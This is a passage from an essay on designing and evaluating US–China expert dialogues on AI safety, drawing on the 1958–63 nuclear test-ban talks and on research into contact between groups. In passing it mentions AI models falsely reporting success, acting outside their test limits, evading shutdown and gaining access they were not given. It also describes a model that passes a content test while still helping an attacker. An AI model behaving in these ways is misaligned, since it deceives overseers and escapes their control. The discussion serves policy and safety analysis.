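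To examine the remaining 3 points, each laboratory can run the other's prompts. Both should use the same settings, and should first compare the digital fingerprints (short codes that change if anyone alters the file) of their copies of the model. The seismologists had a similar problem when the rock between Soviet explosions and their instruments made the explosions look too big, and they solved it by measuring the rock.

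### How joint fact-finding goes wrong

The most obvious danger is that one side selects its data. In the 1980s, Soviet censors cut articles about alleged treaty violations out of Western journals before the journals reached Soviet libraries. They even removed articles that defended the Soviet Union, according to Amramina and Pilipenko. In the United States, seismologists disagreed enough that the Reagan administration could choose whichever opinion suited it without resorting to censorship.

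An AI laboratory can distort its findings by choosing which results to publish, without inventing any data. Suppose a model's true rate of misbehavior is 15% in both countries. A laboratory that ran five batches of 200 trials and published only the lowest result would report about 12% on average, while one that published only the highest would report about 18%. This difference would account for nearly the whole gap in the example. Each laboratory should therefore tell the third party about every batch before running it, and explain afterwards why it left any out.

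Unequal access is harder to fix. American seismologists were working in Kazakhstan within weeks, though the Soviets kept them off the test site. The Reagan administration would let their Soviet colleagues visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they also attended a nuclear test and a demonstration of an American measuring device. The Soviets did not accept, so they had to choose the sites without seeing them. Soviet specialists later installed their own equipment beside the American instruments at one station, Deep Springs in California.

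Americans can download many of China's best AI models, but Chinese scientists cannot download the strongest American ones. A study that tested only what each side could obtain would examine Chinese models much more closely than American ones. The delegations could begin with one open model from each country. For a closed model, the owner could run the other side's test while they watched, but the observers would need some way to confirm which model was answering. This is one reason to start the research on verification early.

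Some experts may be unable to publish what they find. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments jointly measured nuclear explosions at both countries' test sites. Two years later Cochran complained that the US government still kept the results secret, although the rules allowed publication if both sides agreed and the Soviet government had no objection. Independent scientists couldn't check the results, and the Senate had to debate the treaty without a full public discussion of them.

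A company scientist could face the same problem if her employer's lawyers object to the findings. The two teams should agree in writing on the terms of publication before they collect data. For example, the company could have thirty days to remove trade secrets, but no right to change the conclusion or block the report. If it won't accept this, the teams should choose another model. They should also agree on a minimum they will publish whatever happens, such as the question, the method, the two percentages and any dissent.

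Results can also arrive too late to matter. The coalition in Maine was too optimistic about its timetable and had to revise it, and AI scientists have less time to spare. A company may replace a model before two teams have agreed on how to test it. It helps to study questions that will still matter after the model is replaced, such as why two laboratories score the same transcript differently.

Participants can also prolong joint fact-finding on purpose. Cochran quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that time spent discussing and testing ways to measure nuclear explosions made it easier to hold off demands for a complete test ban. A government that dislikes a proposed AI safety rule could likewise keep asking for one more joint study. The delegations should set a deadline at the start and say what they will recommend if the evidence is still unclear by then.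 If the teams miss the deadline, they can publish what they have and list the work they didn't finish.

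## Deciding when technical framing helps and when it hides disagreement

A joint study answers only the question the two delegations choose. If the twenty-four scientists measure how often a model falsely reports success, they have chosen to discuss that instead of who may buy advanced chips. This can be sensible, because it gives them something to work on together. But the dispute they left out may later undo whatever they agreed, as American and Soviet scientists found in 1959.

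### Why scientists can sometimes talk when governments can't

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose knowledge gives them a say in policy. Under Haas's definition in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, members must share more than faith in the scientific method. They also share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and practical work on that problem.

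Haas observes that governments don't always know what they want. When a problem is new and complicated, officials can't tell which policy would serve their country, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain how the problem works, and the officials may discover an interest they had overlooked. If experts in several countries give similar advice, their governments' policies can converge. Experts who take posts in ministries and international bodies can keep the cooperation going after the original reasons for it have weakened.

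Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes how a group of American experts worked out the theory of nuclear arms control and the US government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiations. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The group was made up of several factions with some common ground against their rivals, so experts can have influence without agreeing on everything. But the ideas came from one country, and its government selected them. A Chinese delegation might reasonably worry that "shared" AI safety concepts will be chosen in the same way.

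It is hard to say how often experts have this kind of influence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research had looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers also have a reason to pick cases where the experts achieved something.

The scientists in the invented meeting probably meet only part of Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They mostly share standards for judging evidence and some beliefs about how AI systems fail, but they may not share a purpose. One may want every country to slow down, while another wants fair access to chips first. The third party can find out by asking each scientist in the preparatory calls what governments should do. If the answers differ widely, common methods will still help the scientists compare test results, but won't lead them to give the same advice at home.

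### What a technical agenda can leave out

In Haas's account, decisions remain political even when experts advise on them. Someone still has to decide who gets what and who bears the burden, and when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts disagree, the outcome tends to depend on politics. He also notes a school of thought in which leaders follow technical advice only when it serves aims they already have.

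Even choosing a unit of measurement can favour one side. Suppose the scientists propose that each country report every training run above a certain amount of computing power. Engineers can discuss the threshold calmly, but a country short of advanced chips may suspect that reporting is the first step towards a cap that would keep it behind the leader. A threshold based on the number of users would cover different companies. Engineers can explain what each threshold would detect, but they can't say on technical grounds which country should bear the burden.

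The side that wrote the terms also starts with an advantage. If American companies designed the standard tests, Chinese scientists have to spend the first session learning them, and their objections to a test can sound like ignorance.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts

From 1946 to 1957 the United States wanted a working system of control before any agreement on nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how scientists came to be seen as a way to break the deadlock. President Eisenhower insisted that experts agree on how to detect nuclear tests before diplomats discussed a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had objected that experts could not solve political problems, but accepted this condition in May 1958. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the American scientists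 would treat the subject as purely technical and need no political guidance. Their delegation nevertheless included an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a chairman, the physicist James Fisk, whom Washington considered neutral.

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August and argued for three days about the purpose of the conference. Then the Soviet side dropped the subject. By late July, Fisk reported concessions in *Telegram Denuc 103 From Geneva*, including "acceptance of non-political wording" on one part of the conclusions.

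The political question of "parity" in the body that would run the control system kept coming up. Yevgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet delegation, wanted the experts to recognise the need for it. According to Villard (1958), in *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva*, he said that nobody could set up the body until the two sides had settled this. Fisk answered that he could not discuss it under any circumstances. He was probably right that physicists should not decide the question, but it was still unsettled when they went home.

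The experts concluded that a workable control system was technically feasible but admitted that it would have limits. N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* describes a proposed network of 170 to 180 control posts around the world. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like underground explosions of about five kilotons. Their conclusions about underground tests were based on measurements of a single American explosion of 1.7 kilotons.

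Both governments welcomed the report but drew different conclusions from it. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower called it most important that Soviet experts had agreed supervision was possible. He offered to renew a halt in testing only year by year, however, and only if there was progress on other arms control measures. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that Khrushchev rejected these conditions and told *Pravda* that the experts had confirmed what Moscow had said all along.

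### How new data split the scientists

Before the diplomats began work on October 31, 1958, the United States had finished another series of tests, which included seven underground explosions and gave seismologists much better data. The data showed that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, American seismologists concluded that what the Geneva report had said about five-kiloton explosions was closer to the truth for explosions of about twenty kilotons. So a country might be able to hide an explosion four times as large as the report had implied.

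American officials expected Moscow to be suspicious, and agreed to show the data to the Soviet delegation before telling the press. The Soviet side refused for months to consider the data. When the scientists met again in November 1959, Fedorov treated the 1958 report almost as a legal text. Part of the argument was about the American seismograph, which did not exactly match the 1958 specifications, though Fisk replied that no existing instrument did.

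The scientists also fitted different formulas to the explosions. With *M* for the strength of the seismic signal on a magnitude scale and *Y* for the size of the explosion in kilotons, Barth gives them as:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

| Size of explosion | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
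| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but give different results for smaller explosions, which are the ones a cheating government would try to hide. The Soviet scientists had excluded the data from the smaller explosions. Their formula rated a one-kiloton test as stronger, and fewer earthquakes are that strong, so the control system would have fewer false alarms. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually said 3,000.

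Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to stress disagreement. The Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. Yet on the questions the two sides disputed, where the data left room for judgement, every scientist's position matched his nationality. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported arms control, and Albert Latter, who opposed a ban, both defended a theory that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern.

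The political questions returned as well. The Western draft treaty of 1961 in effect gave each side four of the eleven seats on a control commission, and nonaligned countries the other three, so the diplomats had to deal with something very like Fedorov's parity. In 1962, Jacobson and Stein write, the two sides almost exchanged positions on the science. Soviet diplomats now said that each country's own instruments were good enough, and Western diplomats cited the experts' 1958 report as proof that they weren't.

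Some new data should have made agreement easier. The Americans had asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union when the usual estimate was 60 to 100 suspicious events above the agreed threshold. Later research suggested there would be only 10 to 15 such events, but by then the Soviet government was rejecting international inspection as a cover for spying. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, on which the scientists had disagreed. American officials had already discussed a ban on atmospheric tests alone as a fallback in December 1958.

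Technical talks got the two governments into a negotiation that eleven years of political argument had not produced. The scientists' mistake was to agree on an estimate based on one explosion without agreeing on what to do if the estimate changed. The later seismic group in Geneva avoided much of this trouble by sharing measurements and leaving governments to draw the conclusions.

### Who decides what counts as an AI risk

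Dong Ting of Tsinghua thinks AI is especially open to this kind of dispute. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), she argues that people first build a story about risk and then work out which technical threats follow from it. In her account, Americans emphasise existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an indispensable partner in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, which suits their experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies favour tests that make their own methods look good. She concludes that whoever gets a definition of risk accepted as scientific consensus has gained a form of power.

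She contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose dangers she considers objective and measurable. But the seismologists of 1959 could not agree on how to calculate the size of an explosion, so scientists can have the same disputes about measurable dangers.

Dong also oversimplifies the American side. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, note that the Trump administration was avoiding the word "safety" months before her article appeared. A warning can also be true even if a company gains from it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests this year. Dong acknowledges that solid technical research remains essential however people define the risks. Her argument is most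 useful as a reason to ask who chose a definition and what it leaves out.

American writers on the official talks want to leave some subjects out of them. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants a narrow agenda on extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He would reject loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures. Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic talks, and he expects the two sides never to agree on censorship.

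Keeping chip exports off the agenda is practical, because a dialogue that has to resolve them first may never reach testing. But it also favours the American side, and the Chinese officials who objected to the export controls in Geneva in 2024 are unlikely to have seen them as a distraction. An organiser can use the narrow agenda if she tells both delegations that it is a choice and where else they can raise the excluded issues.

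Singer also offers some evidence that the technical common ground is real. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. That is more common ground than two governments have when they only use the same adjective.

### What matching documents show

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 documents from governments and companies, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers who read Chinese and English marked each passage about an AI risk or a way of governing AI. They called the overlap on a topic strong if most or all of the material matched, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings.

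| Overlap | Some of the topics |
|---|---|
| Strong | Telling users about AI systems; reliability; bringing different groups together; using AI to improve safety |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; testing; outside audits; bias |
| Weak | Privacy; liability; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power |

The overlap tends to be strongest where agreement requires the least from people. Hardly anyone opposes reliable systems or meetings with stakeholders, whereas liability and disclosure would make someone pay or reveal something. Pilot projects are an exception, since they also require little but show weak overlap.

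Chinese and American documents both mention the danger that AI could help someone make chemical weapons, but this apparent agreement can hide differences in how each country frames the danger. A Chinese state-linked institute first listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, and later renamed the category. The American executive order of 2023 focused on how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do with the internet.

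These approaches can give opposite results. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from an old encyclopedia would fail a test for forbidden content, though it adds almost nothing to what an attacker could find in a library. A second model might refuse every question that names a weapon but help a user solve the practical problems of making one, as long as he never mentions it. This model would pass the content test, yet it is far more dangerous. Two delegations could therefore agree that "developers must test models for chemical risks" and still approve different models, because one tests for forbidden content and the other tests how much a model would help an attacker.

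The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the 2023 order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Two authors graded each overlap separately and then talked until they agreed, but the team did not measure how consistently its members had coded the passages. The authors also note that common ground isn't necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.

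When both sides use the same words, participants can raise a subject without leaving their official vocabulary. This helps whoever plans the agenda, because a cautious participant is more likely to discuss a topic her government has already written about. But shared words are weak evidence that the two governments would accept the same rule. Kimmel gives the example of Xi's call in July for "secure and controllable" AI. An American may take "controllable" to mean that people can switch the system off, while a Chinese official may also mean that no foreign company can switch it off.

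### A register of deferred questions

A reasonable rule is to begin the joint work with a technical question, write down every political question the group puts aside, and decide when to return to each one. In the invented meeting, both sides describe their fears on the first morning, before the joint work starts, so nobody has to pretend that the politics don't exist.

To decide whether a question belongs in the register, the facilitator can ask, "If we had perfect data, would we still disagree?" With perfect data, the scientists of 1959 would have known how strong a one-kiloton explosion looks, but they could still have disagreed about how many foreign inspectors the Soviet Union should admit. If a question has both a technical part and a part that data can't settle, the group works on the technical part and records the rest in the register.

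The register might look like this by the end of the second day:

| Deferred question | Work it could block | When it returns |
|---|---|---|
| May a government use shared safety results in decisions on chip exports? | Exchange of test results | Before the first exchange |
| Who appoints the members of a joint testing body, and how many come from each side? | Any proposal for such a body | As soon as a draft mentions one |
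| Does "harmful output" include political speech? | A shared set of test questions | When either side proposes questions |
| How many false alarms should each country tolerate from an incident channel? | The threshold for a report | The plenary on the third morning |

The third party keeps the register in both languages, without names. Either delegation can add a question in its own words, but neither can delete one. Every entry needs a date or event for returning to it, because a question put off until "later" is easily dropped. The plenary on the third morning could spend its last twenty minutes on the list. The scientists won't be able to answer most of the questions, but they can agree on who will put each one to which officials.

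Technical findings also need an agreed trigger for review. For example, the group could agree to reopen any conclusion if a key estimate doubles or halves. The 1958 estimate quadrupled within months, and such a rule would have let the Americans ask for a new meeting without seeming to break their word. The Soviet scientists could still have suspected data that came only from American tests, which is a reason to agree beforehand whose data can trigger a review.

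A delegation could abuse the register by filling it with demands and refusing to continue until the other side meets them. Technical work should therefore continue by default, and pause for an entry only if nobody could use the result until that entry is answered. The first entry in the table justifies a pause, because a Chinese laboratory would be foolish to hand over results without knowing how Washington might use them, but the other entries can wait.

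The rule doesn't suit every meeting. If one side has come mainly for the political question, opening with test methods will look like evasion, and it is better to give that question an hour at the start even if nothing comes of it. Beginning with a measurement is also pointless if the two sides disagree about whether what it measures is dangerous at all.

### Signs that an agreement is only verbal

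Before the group adopts a sentence, the facilitator can look for several warning signs:

- **The two sides name different cases.** Each delegation writes down three events that the sentence would cover, without seeing the other's list. If the Americans list an agent that evades shutdown and the Chinese list a chatbot that spreads rumours, they have agreed on a sentence and nothing else.
- **Nobody can describe a violation.** Ask what a company would have to do to break the rule. Silence usually means that the rule forbids nothing.
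- **Each side expects to tell its government that it won.** Both can sometimes be right, but Eisenhower and Khrushchev were each pleased with the report of 1958 for reasons that the other rejected.
- **The wording grew vaguer as support for it grew.** Compare the first draft with the last. If "report within a day" has become "strengthen communication", the disagreement was probably about the day.
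- **People defend the text against new evidence.** When someone answers a question about data by quoting the agreement, as Fedorov did, the two sides no longer agree about the facts.

Vague wording is sometimes useful. In 1962 eight countries outside the two blocs wrote a memorandum on the test ban that Jacobson and Stein describe as deliberately ambiguous, and the next Western draft moved considerably towards it. The diplomats could use the memorandum because they knew it left questions open. If the scientists choose a vague sentence for the same reason, they should record the precise question behind it in the register, so that nobody in Washington or Beijing thinks the sentence settles that question.

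## Judging whether a workshop worked

The twenty-four scientists' meeting could produce a clear list of ideas and a full register of deferred questions and still achieve nothing. Rouhana says that for a workshop to succeed with its participants, they must learn something about the other side, retain it once they are home, and use it in what they say and do there. He treats the effect on the conflict as a separate question, because a workshop can meet all three conditions and leave the conflict unchanged.

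Learning here means gaining specific knowledge of the other side, not only liking it better. For example, an American might arrive believing that "the Chinese" want open models and leave knowing which Chinese institutions want them, which ones worry about them, and what would happen to an official who proposed restricting them.

Even experienced people have trouble retaining what they learn. Rouhana and Kelman ran a workshop for high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians that met over several years. At each meeting they saw signs that participants couldn't always apply earlier insights to new events, particularly when relations outside the workshop had worsened. At home, the participants had heard only one side's explanation of each event. AI scientists could have the same trouble after a new round of export controls.

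A participant who remembers what she learned may still keep it to herself because she fears being accused of siding with the enemy. Others qualify the insight until they have said very little. Suppose an American scientist wants to tell a Senate aide that Chinese laboratories will hide incidents if they can lose access to chips each time they report one. If she says only that "Chinese incentives deserve further study", she hasn't used the insight, even though she remembers it.

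### Why the people involved overrate their effect

Participants have given up time and sometimes taken a risk to attend, so they have a reason to believe the workshop was worthwhile. Organisers have reputations and grants at stake. Rouhana thinks a third cause of overly favourable judgements is harder to correct. Organisers see the conflict mainly through the workshop, so they can mistake changes among the participants for changes in the conflict. When the participants come to trust each other, the organisers report that they have built trust between the two sides.

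He also points out that four to eight participants per side are very few compared with the thousands of others who could influence the public. This objection is probably weaker for AI, because a handful of companies build the strongest models and twelve well-chosen scientists could know many of the people who make decisions about them.

At the Brookings event in January 2025, participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue assessed it, as did the head of its American delegation and its funder. Xiao Qian, who had been involved from the start, was among the more cautious. She thought the dialogue had met its original aims of mutual understanding and trust among the experts, but said that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Participants are in a good position to judge whether they understand and trust each other, but claims about governments need other evidence.

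### Experiments with workshops

Cross and Rosenthal's *Three Models of Conflict Resolution* (1999) reports the experiment closest to Kelman's method. They paired Jewish and Arab students to discuss the dispute over Jerusalem in one of three ways. Some pairs used distributive bargaining, in which each side tries to get the larger share. Others used integrative bargaining, in which the two sides look for trades that benefit both. The rest used interactive problem solving, Kelman's approach. As Cross and Rosenthal had predicted, these students ended up the least pessimistic about the conflict, and their attitudes towards the other group improved most. The abstract doesn't report the sample size or effect sizes.

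That favours problem solving over bargaining, at least between students who don't represent anyone. But a senior scientist answers to an employer and perhaps a ministry. A scientist who leaves a workshop more hopeful about Beijing or Washington may also be mistaken, so less pessimism isn't always an improvement.

The best evidence that a workshop's effects can last comes from Sri Lanka. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) studied people who had attended a four-day workshop. A year later, they showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group than two comparison groups did. They also gave more money to help that group's poor children, which is more convincing than an answer on a questionnaire. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference. If the participants were more open-minded to begin with,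 the workshop can't explain all of the difference.

A randomised trial of a reconciliation programme at the University of Colombo was less encouraging. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the programme may have had little effect on attitudes, partly because it was short. Neither Sri Lankan study tested anything like the behaviour that AI talks need, since donating a little money is very different from telling a minister something he doesn't want to hear, as a scientist may have to do.

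### Experiments with contact between groups

Far more researchers have tested the broader idea that contact between groups reduces prejudice. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact works best when the groups have equal status, common goals, a need to cooperate and the support of authorities. The organizers of a well-designed workshop try to provide all four.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019) looked for studies that randomly assigned people to contact with another group and measured the outcome at least a day later. Random assignment matters because less prejudiced people seek out contact, as workshop participants often do. Of the hundreds of studies they reviewed, only 27 qualified.

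The average effect across the 27 studies was 0.39 standard deviations, which would put the average participant above about 65% of the comparison group. But in the three studies whose researchers had published an analysis plan beforehand, the average was only 0.016 standard deviations. Thirteen of the studies studied college students, and only six studied adults over 25. None tested interracial contact among people over 25.

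Newer trials fill part of that gap. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) combined 41 experiments with a total of 39,623 participants. The average age was above 25 in about half of the experiments. He counted only outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as their main ones. Contact alone had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people who give a friendly answer from 50% to 54%. Contact combined with something else, such as job training, had an effect of 0.13 standard deviations.

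In *Reducing Prejudice*, Clochard (2026) found a larger average effect, about 0.3 across 61 papers, but concluded that the evidence offers limited guidance on which types of contact work best. Clochard also found signs of publication bias, which arises when disappointing results go unpublished. Lowe's method avoids most of this bias, so his figures seem the better guide.

People in these experiments also grew friendlier toward the individuals they had met than toward those individuals' group as a whole. Lowe describes a trial in which Iraqi Christians joined either all-Christian football teams or teams that included Muslims. Six months after it ended, those from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But the trial had no detectable effect on whether they visited a restaurant in Mosul or gave money to a mixed charity. In Norway, soldiers who shared a room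 with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but their views on whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live were no more positive.

Twelve Americans could likewise come to trust twelve Chinese colleagues and still misjudge China's laboratories. Prejudice may also be the wrong thing to measure. Many AI scientists have worked with people from the other country for years, so a workshop may have little prejudice to reduce. The organisers need to know whether participants understand what the other country's companies and officials are likely to do, which the contact experiments mostly didn't measure.

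One trial in Lowe's review provides some support for joint technical work. A factory in West Bengal randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims tended to improve only on tasks that required constant coordination, although mixed teams were less productive on those tasks. Two laboratories that have to explain why their test results differ may therefore learn more about each other than two delegations exchanging presentations, though they may also find the work more frustrating.

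A workshop can appear to have helped when the meeting it is compared with did harm. In a Nigerian experiment, researchers gave young Christian and Muslim men sixteen weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some with only one religion. Prejudice didn't change. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion group had begun to discriminate more than men who took no class. An organiser who compared a US–China workshop with an all-American one could be misled in the same way.

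### From the workshops to Oslo

It is harder to test claims about transfer, because nobody can rerun history without the workshop. Kelman argued that his meetings contributed to the Oslo accords by three routes:

- They prepared people who could later negotiate productively.
- They produced information and ideas that went into the negotiations.
- They helped create a political atmosphere in which both sides were open to a new relationship.

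Rouhana, his own colleague, found no clear empirical evidence for these claims. He thought strategic reasons played a major part in Israel's decision to negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Israel faced continued confrontation with the Palestinians, the Gulf War had weakened the PLO, and the fall of the Soviet Union had made the United States the dominant power in the region.

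He still thought the hundreds of unofficial meetings might have helped by creating a group of influential people ready to support negotiations once the government had its own reasons to start. This seems more plausible than the idea that workshops caused the talks, but it would mean that any single workshop deserves little credit.

Each of Kelman's routes should have left different evidence. A historian could check the first by comparing lists of workshop participants with lists of negotiators, and asking whether negotiators who had attended behaved differently from those who hadn't. Checking the second requires dated workshop notes and dated drafts of the agreement. The third is the hardest to check, because surveys would have to show that opinion changed first among people the participants had reached.

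### Did unofficial talks put AI on the presidents' agenda?

A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that without Track II dialogues, AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. The participant said the subject was so complicated that someone first had to make officials comfortable recommending it to their leaders. Former officials helped by telling old colleagues about the talks "over a beer".

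That route is believable, but the claim comes from one anonymous participant, and the governments had other reasons to discuss AI. Dong Ting recalled at the Brookings event that by September 2023 AI had become a buzzword in international security and everyone was talking about its risks. Officials could therefore have put it on the agenda without any influence from Track II.

The claim about nuclear weapons has a similar problem. Colin Kahl told the same audience that participants in the dialogue had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". But there were two separate glossaries, published only three months before Lima.

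MacCarthy and Schonander's simpler explanation is that each government already thought this restraint was a good idea for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If they are right, the dialogue didn't create the policy, but it may have made a smaller but useful contribution by showing officials that the other side would be willing to state it in public.

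A workshop's influence is easier to trace when its recommendations are written down and dated. In October 2025, American and Chinese participants meeting in Beijing recommended official talks on AI safety and security and a high-level dialogue on loss of control (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025). Seven months later, Trump and Xi took up the idea of official talks on AI.

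The order of events is consistent with influence, but also with other explanations. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about its Mythos model the turning point. They had also urged official talks before the summit, so their own advocacy may have contributed too.

The official talks match the general idea better than the details. The participants in Beijing wanted the dialogue on loss of control to involve leading laboratories and to be free of "bilateral pressures", whereas the official talks began as part of trade consultations. The text's six recommendations on AI do not include the official channel for reporting AI incidents.

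The text contains about twenty recommendations, on subjects from chips to 6G networks. If each had an independent 10% chance of being adopted within a year for reasons unrelated to the text, the probability that at least one would be adopted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Anyone who cites a recommendation that governments followed should therefore say how many they ignored.

Four kinds of documents could settle most of these disputes:

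- the first internal paper that proposed the topic for the summit, with its date and author
- records of when participants briefed officials, and on what
- drafts from before and after those briefings
- the equivalent papers on the Chinese side.

If an American memo proposed the nuclear statement before any participant had briefed its author, the idea didn't come from the dialogue, although the dialogue might have helped to win support for it. If a draft contains an unusual phrase or exception that only the participants had used, the claim that the dialogue influenced the statement becomes much stronger. Governments will keep most of these papers secret for years, and China may never release its own. The organisers of a new dialogue should therefore keep their own good records from the first day.

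### An evaluation plan for the invented meeting

The evaluator should be someone outside the third party's team. Both delegations should see the evaluation plan before they accept the invitation. The evaluator should also name one main measure in advance, because without one they could easily collect twenty measures and report only the three that improved.

A good main measure is how well participants predict the other side's answers. A month before the meeting, each scientist answers ten yes-or-no questions, such as "Should a company tell its regulator within a day if an AI agent gains access it wasn't given, even if the company can still switch the agent off?" For each question, they also predict how many of the twelve scientists in the other delegation will say yes. If an American predicts that three will say yes and eight do, the error is five.

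If the average error in the scientists' predictions is 4 before the meeting, 2 a week afterwards and 2.5 after six months, they have kept three-quarters of their improvement. At each stage the evaluator should compare predictions with the answers people give at that time, because the meeting may change those answers too.

Participants could predict the other delegation's answers by remembering what twelve people told them. They should also predict the answers of an outside panel, for example thirty AI scientists in each country who didn't attend. Desivilya (1998), in *Jewish-Arab Coexistence in Israel*, examined a similar question in medical teams, which was whether good relations at work carried over to how Jews and Arabs saw each other's people. If the scientists' predictions improve for the delegation but not for the panel, they have learned about the people they met rather than about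 the other country.

| When | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A month before | Participants answer the questions, predict both sets of answers and say how sure they are | Starting point |
| A week after | They repeat the questions and predictions | Learning |
| Six months after | They repeat them again, with two new questions about an event since the meeting | Retention |
| Six months after | They list whom they have briefed, what they told them and what they left out | Use |
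| Six, twelve and twenty-four months after | The evaluator looks for each of the meeting's ideas in official documents | Possible effect on policy |

The two new questions test whether participants can apply what they learned to something the group never discussed. For instance, if a government has just restricted a model, participants could predict whether most of the panel will see the restriction as a safety measure or a trade measure.

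A comparison group is essential because news events can change people's attitudes whether or not they attend a workshop. Rouhana describes a study in which Bargal and Bar compared Arab and Jewish school students who attended workshops with students who didn't, in each of the five years from 1984 to 1988. Participants' attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others. Bargal and Bar concluded that political events might matter more than the workshops. An evaluation of only one good year would have made the workshops look successful.

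The best comparison group for the AI meeting would be scientists on the list for the next one. If two people are equally suitable for a place, the third party could draw lots. Heads of delegation are unlikely to accept this for themselves, but they might accept it for the most junior places.

To trace a workshop's ideas, the evaluator first checks which of them already appear in official documents, since the workshop didn't originate those. On the last day, the third party publishes a digital fingerprint of the final list of ideas. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the list, but anyone who is later given the list can use it to confirm that the list existed on that date. When an official text resembles one of the ideas, the evaluator asks the officials who drafted it where they got it, preferably before telling them about the workshop. The evaluator also reports the ideas that were never taken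 up.

Finding no sign after two years that an idea was used doesn't prove that it was useless. Rouhana thinks some ideas go unused until power or leadership changes, though he admits that they may never produce anything. Organisers should write down when they will stop waiting, or they can excuse every failure by saying that the benefits are still to come.

Questionnaires also have drawbacks. Rouhana warns that they can intrude on the discussion and that many participants resent becoming research subjects. The answers would also interest both countries' intelligence services. The questionnaire should take about fifteen minutes, avoid anything confidential and never ask what participants think of their own governments. The evaluator can identify the forms by codes that only the participants know, and destroy the forms after the last comparison.

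### How little twenty people can show

Even a careful evaluation of one workshop can reliably detect only a very large effect. Suppose ten participants and ten scientists from the comparison group complete every questionnaire. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the effect would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of that size would put the average participant above 90% of the comparison group. The table shows how many people it would take to detect the average effects in the three reviews.

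| Review | Average effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Paluck and colleagues | 0.39 | about 105 |
| Clochard | 0.3 | about 175 |
| Lowe, contact combined with something else | 0.13 | about 930 |
| Lowe, contact alone | 0.08 | about 2,450 |

If all twenty-four participants and twenty-four others answered, the limit would fall only to about 0.8. Adjusting for each person's score before the meeting would also lower the limit, from 1.3 to about 0.95 for two groups of ten if scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7. A workshop may improve predictions more than ordinary contact reduces prejudice, since participants spend two and a half days on the subject of the questions. But nobody seems to have measured this, so planning for such a large effect would be optimistic.

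A small study can also overestimate an effect. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.39, every significant positive result will be more than twice the true effect. If no result is significant, the evaluator still can't conclude that the workshop failed.

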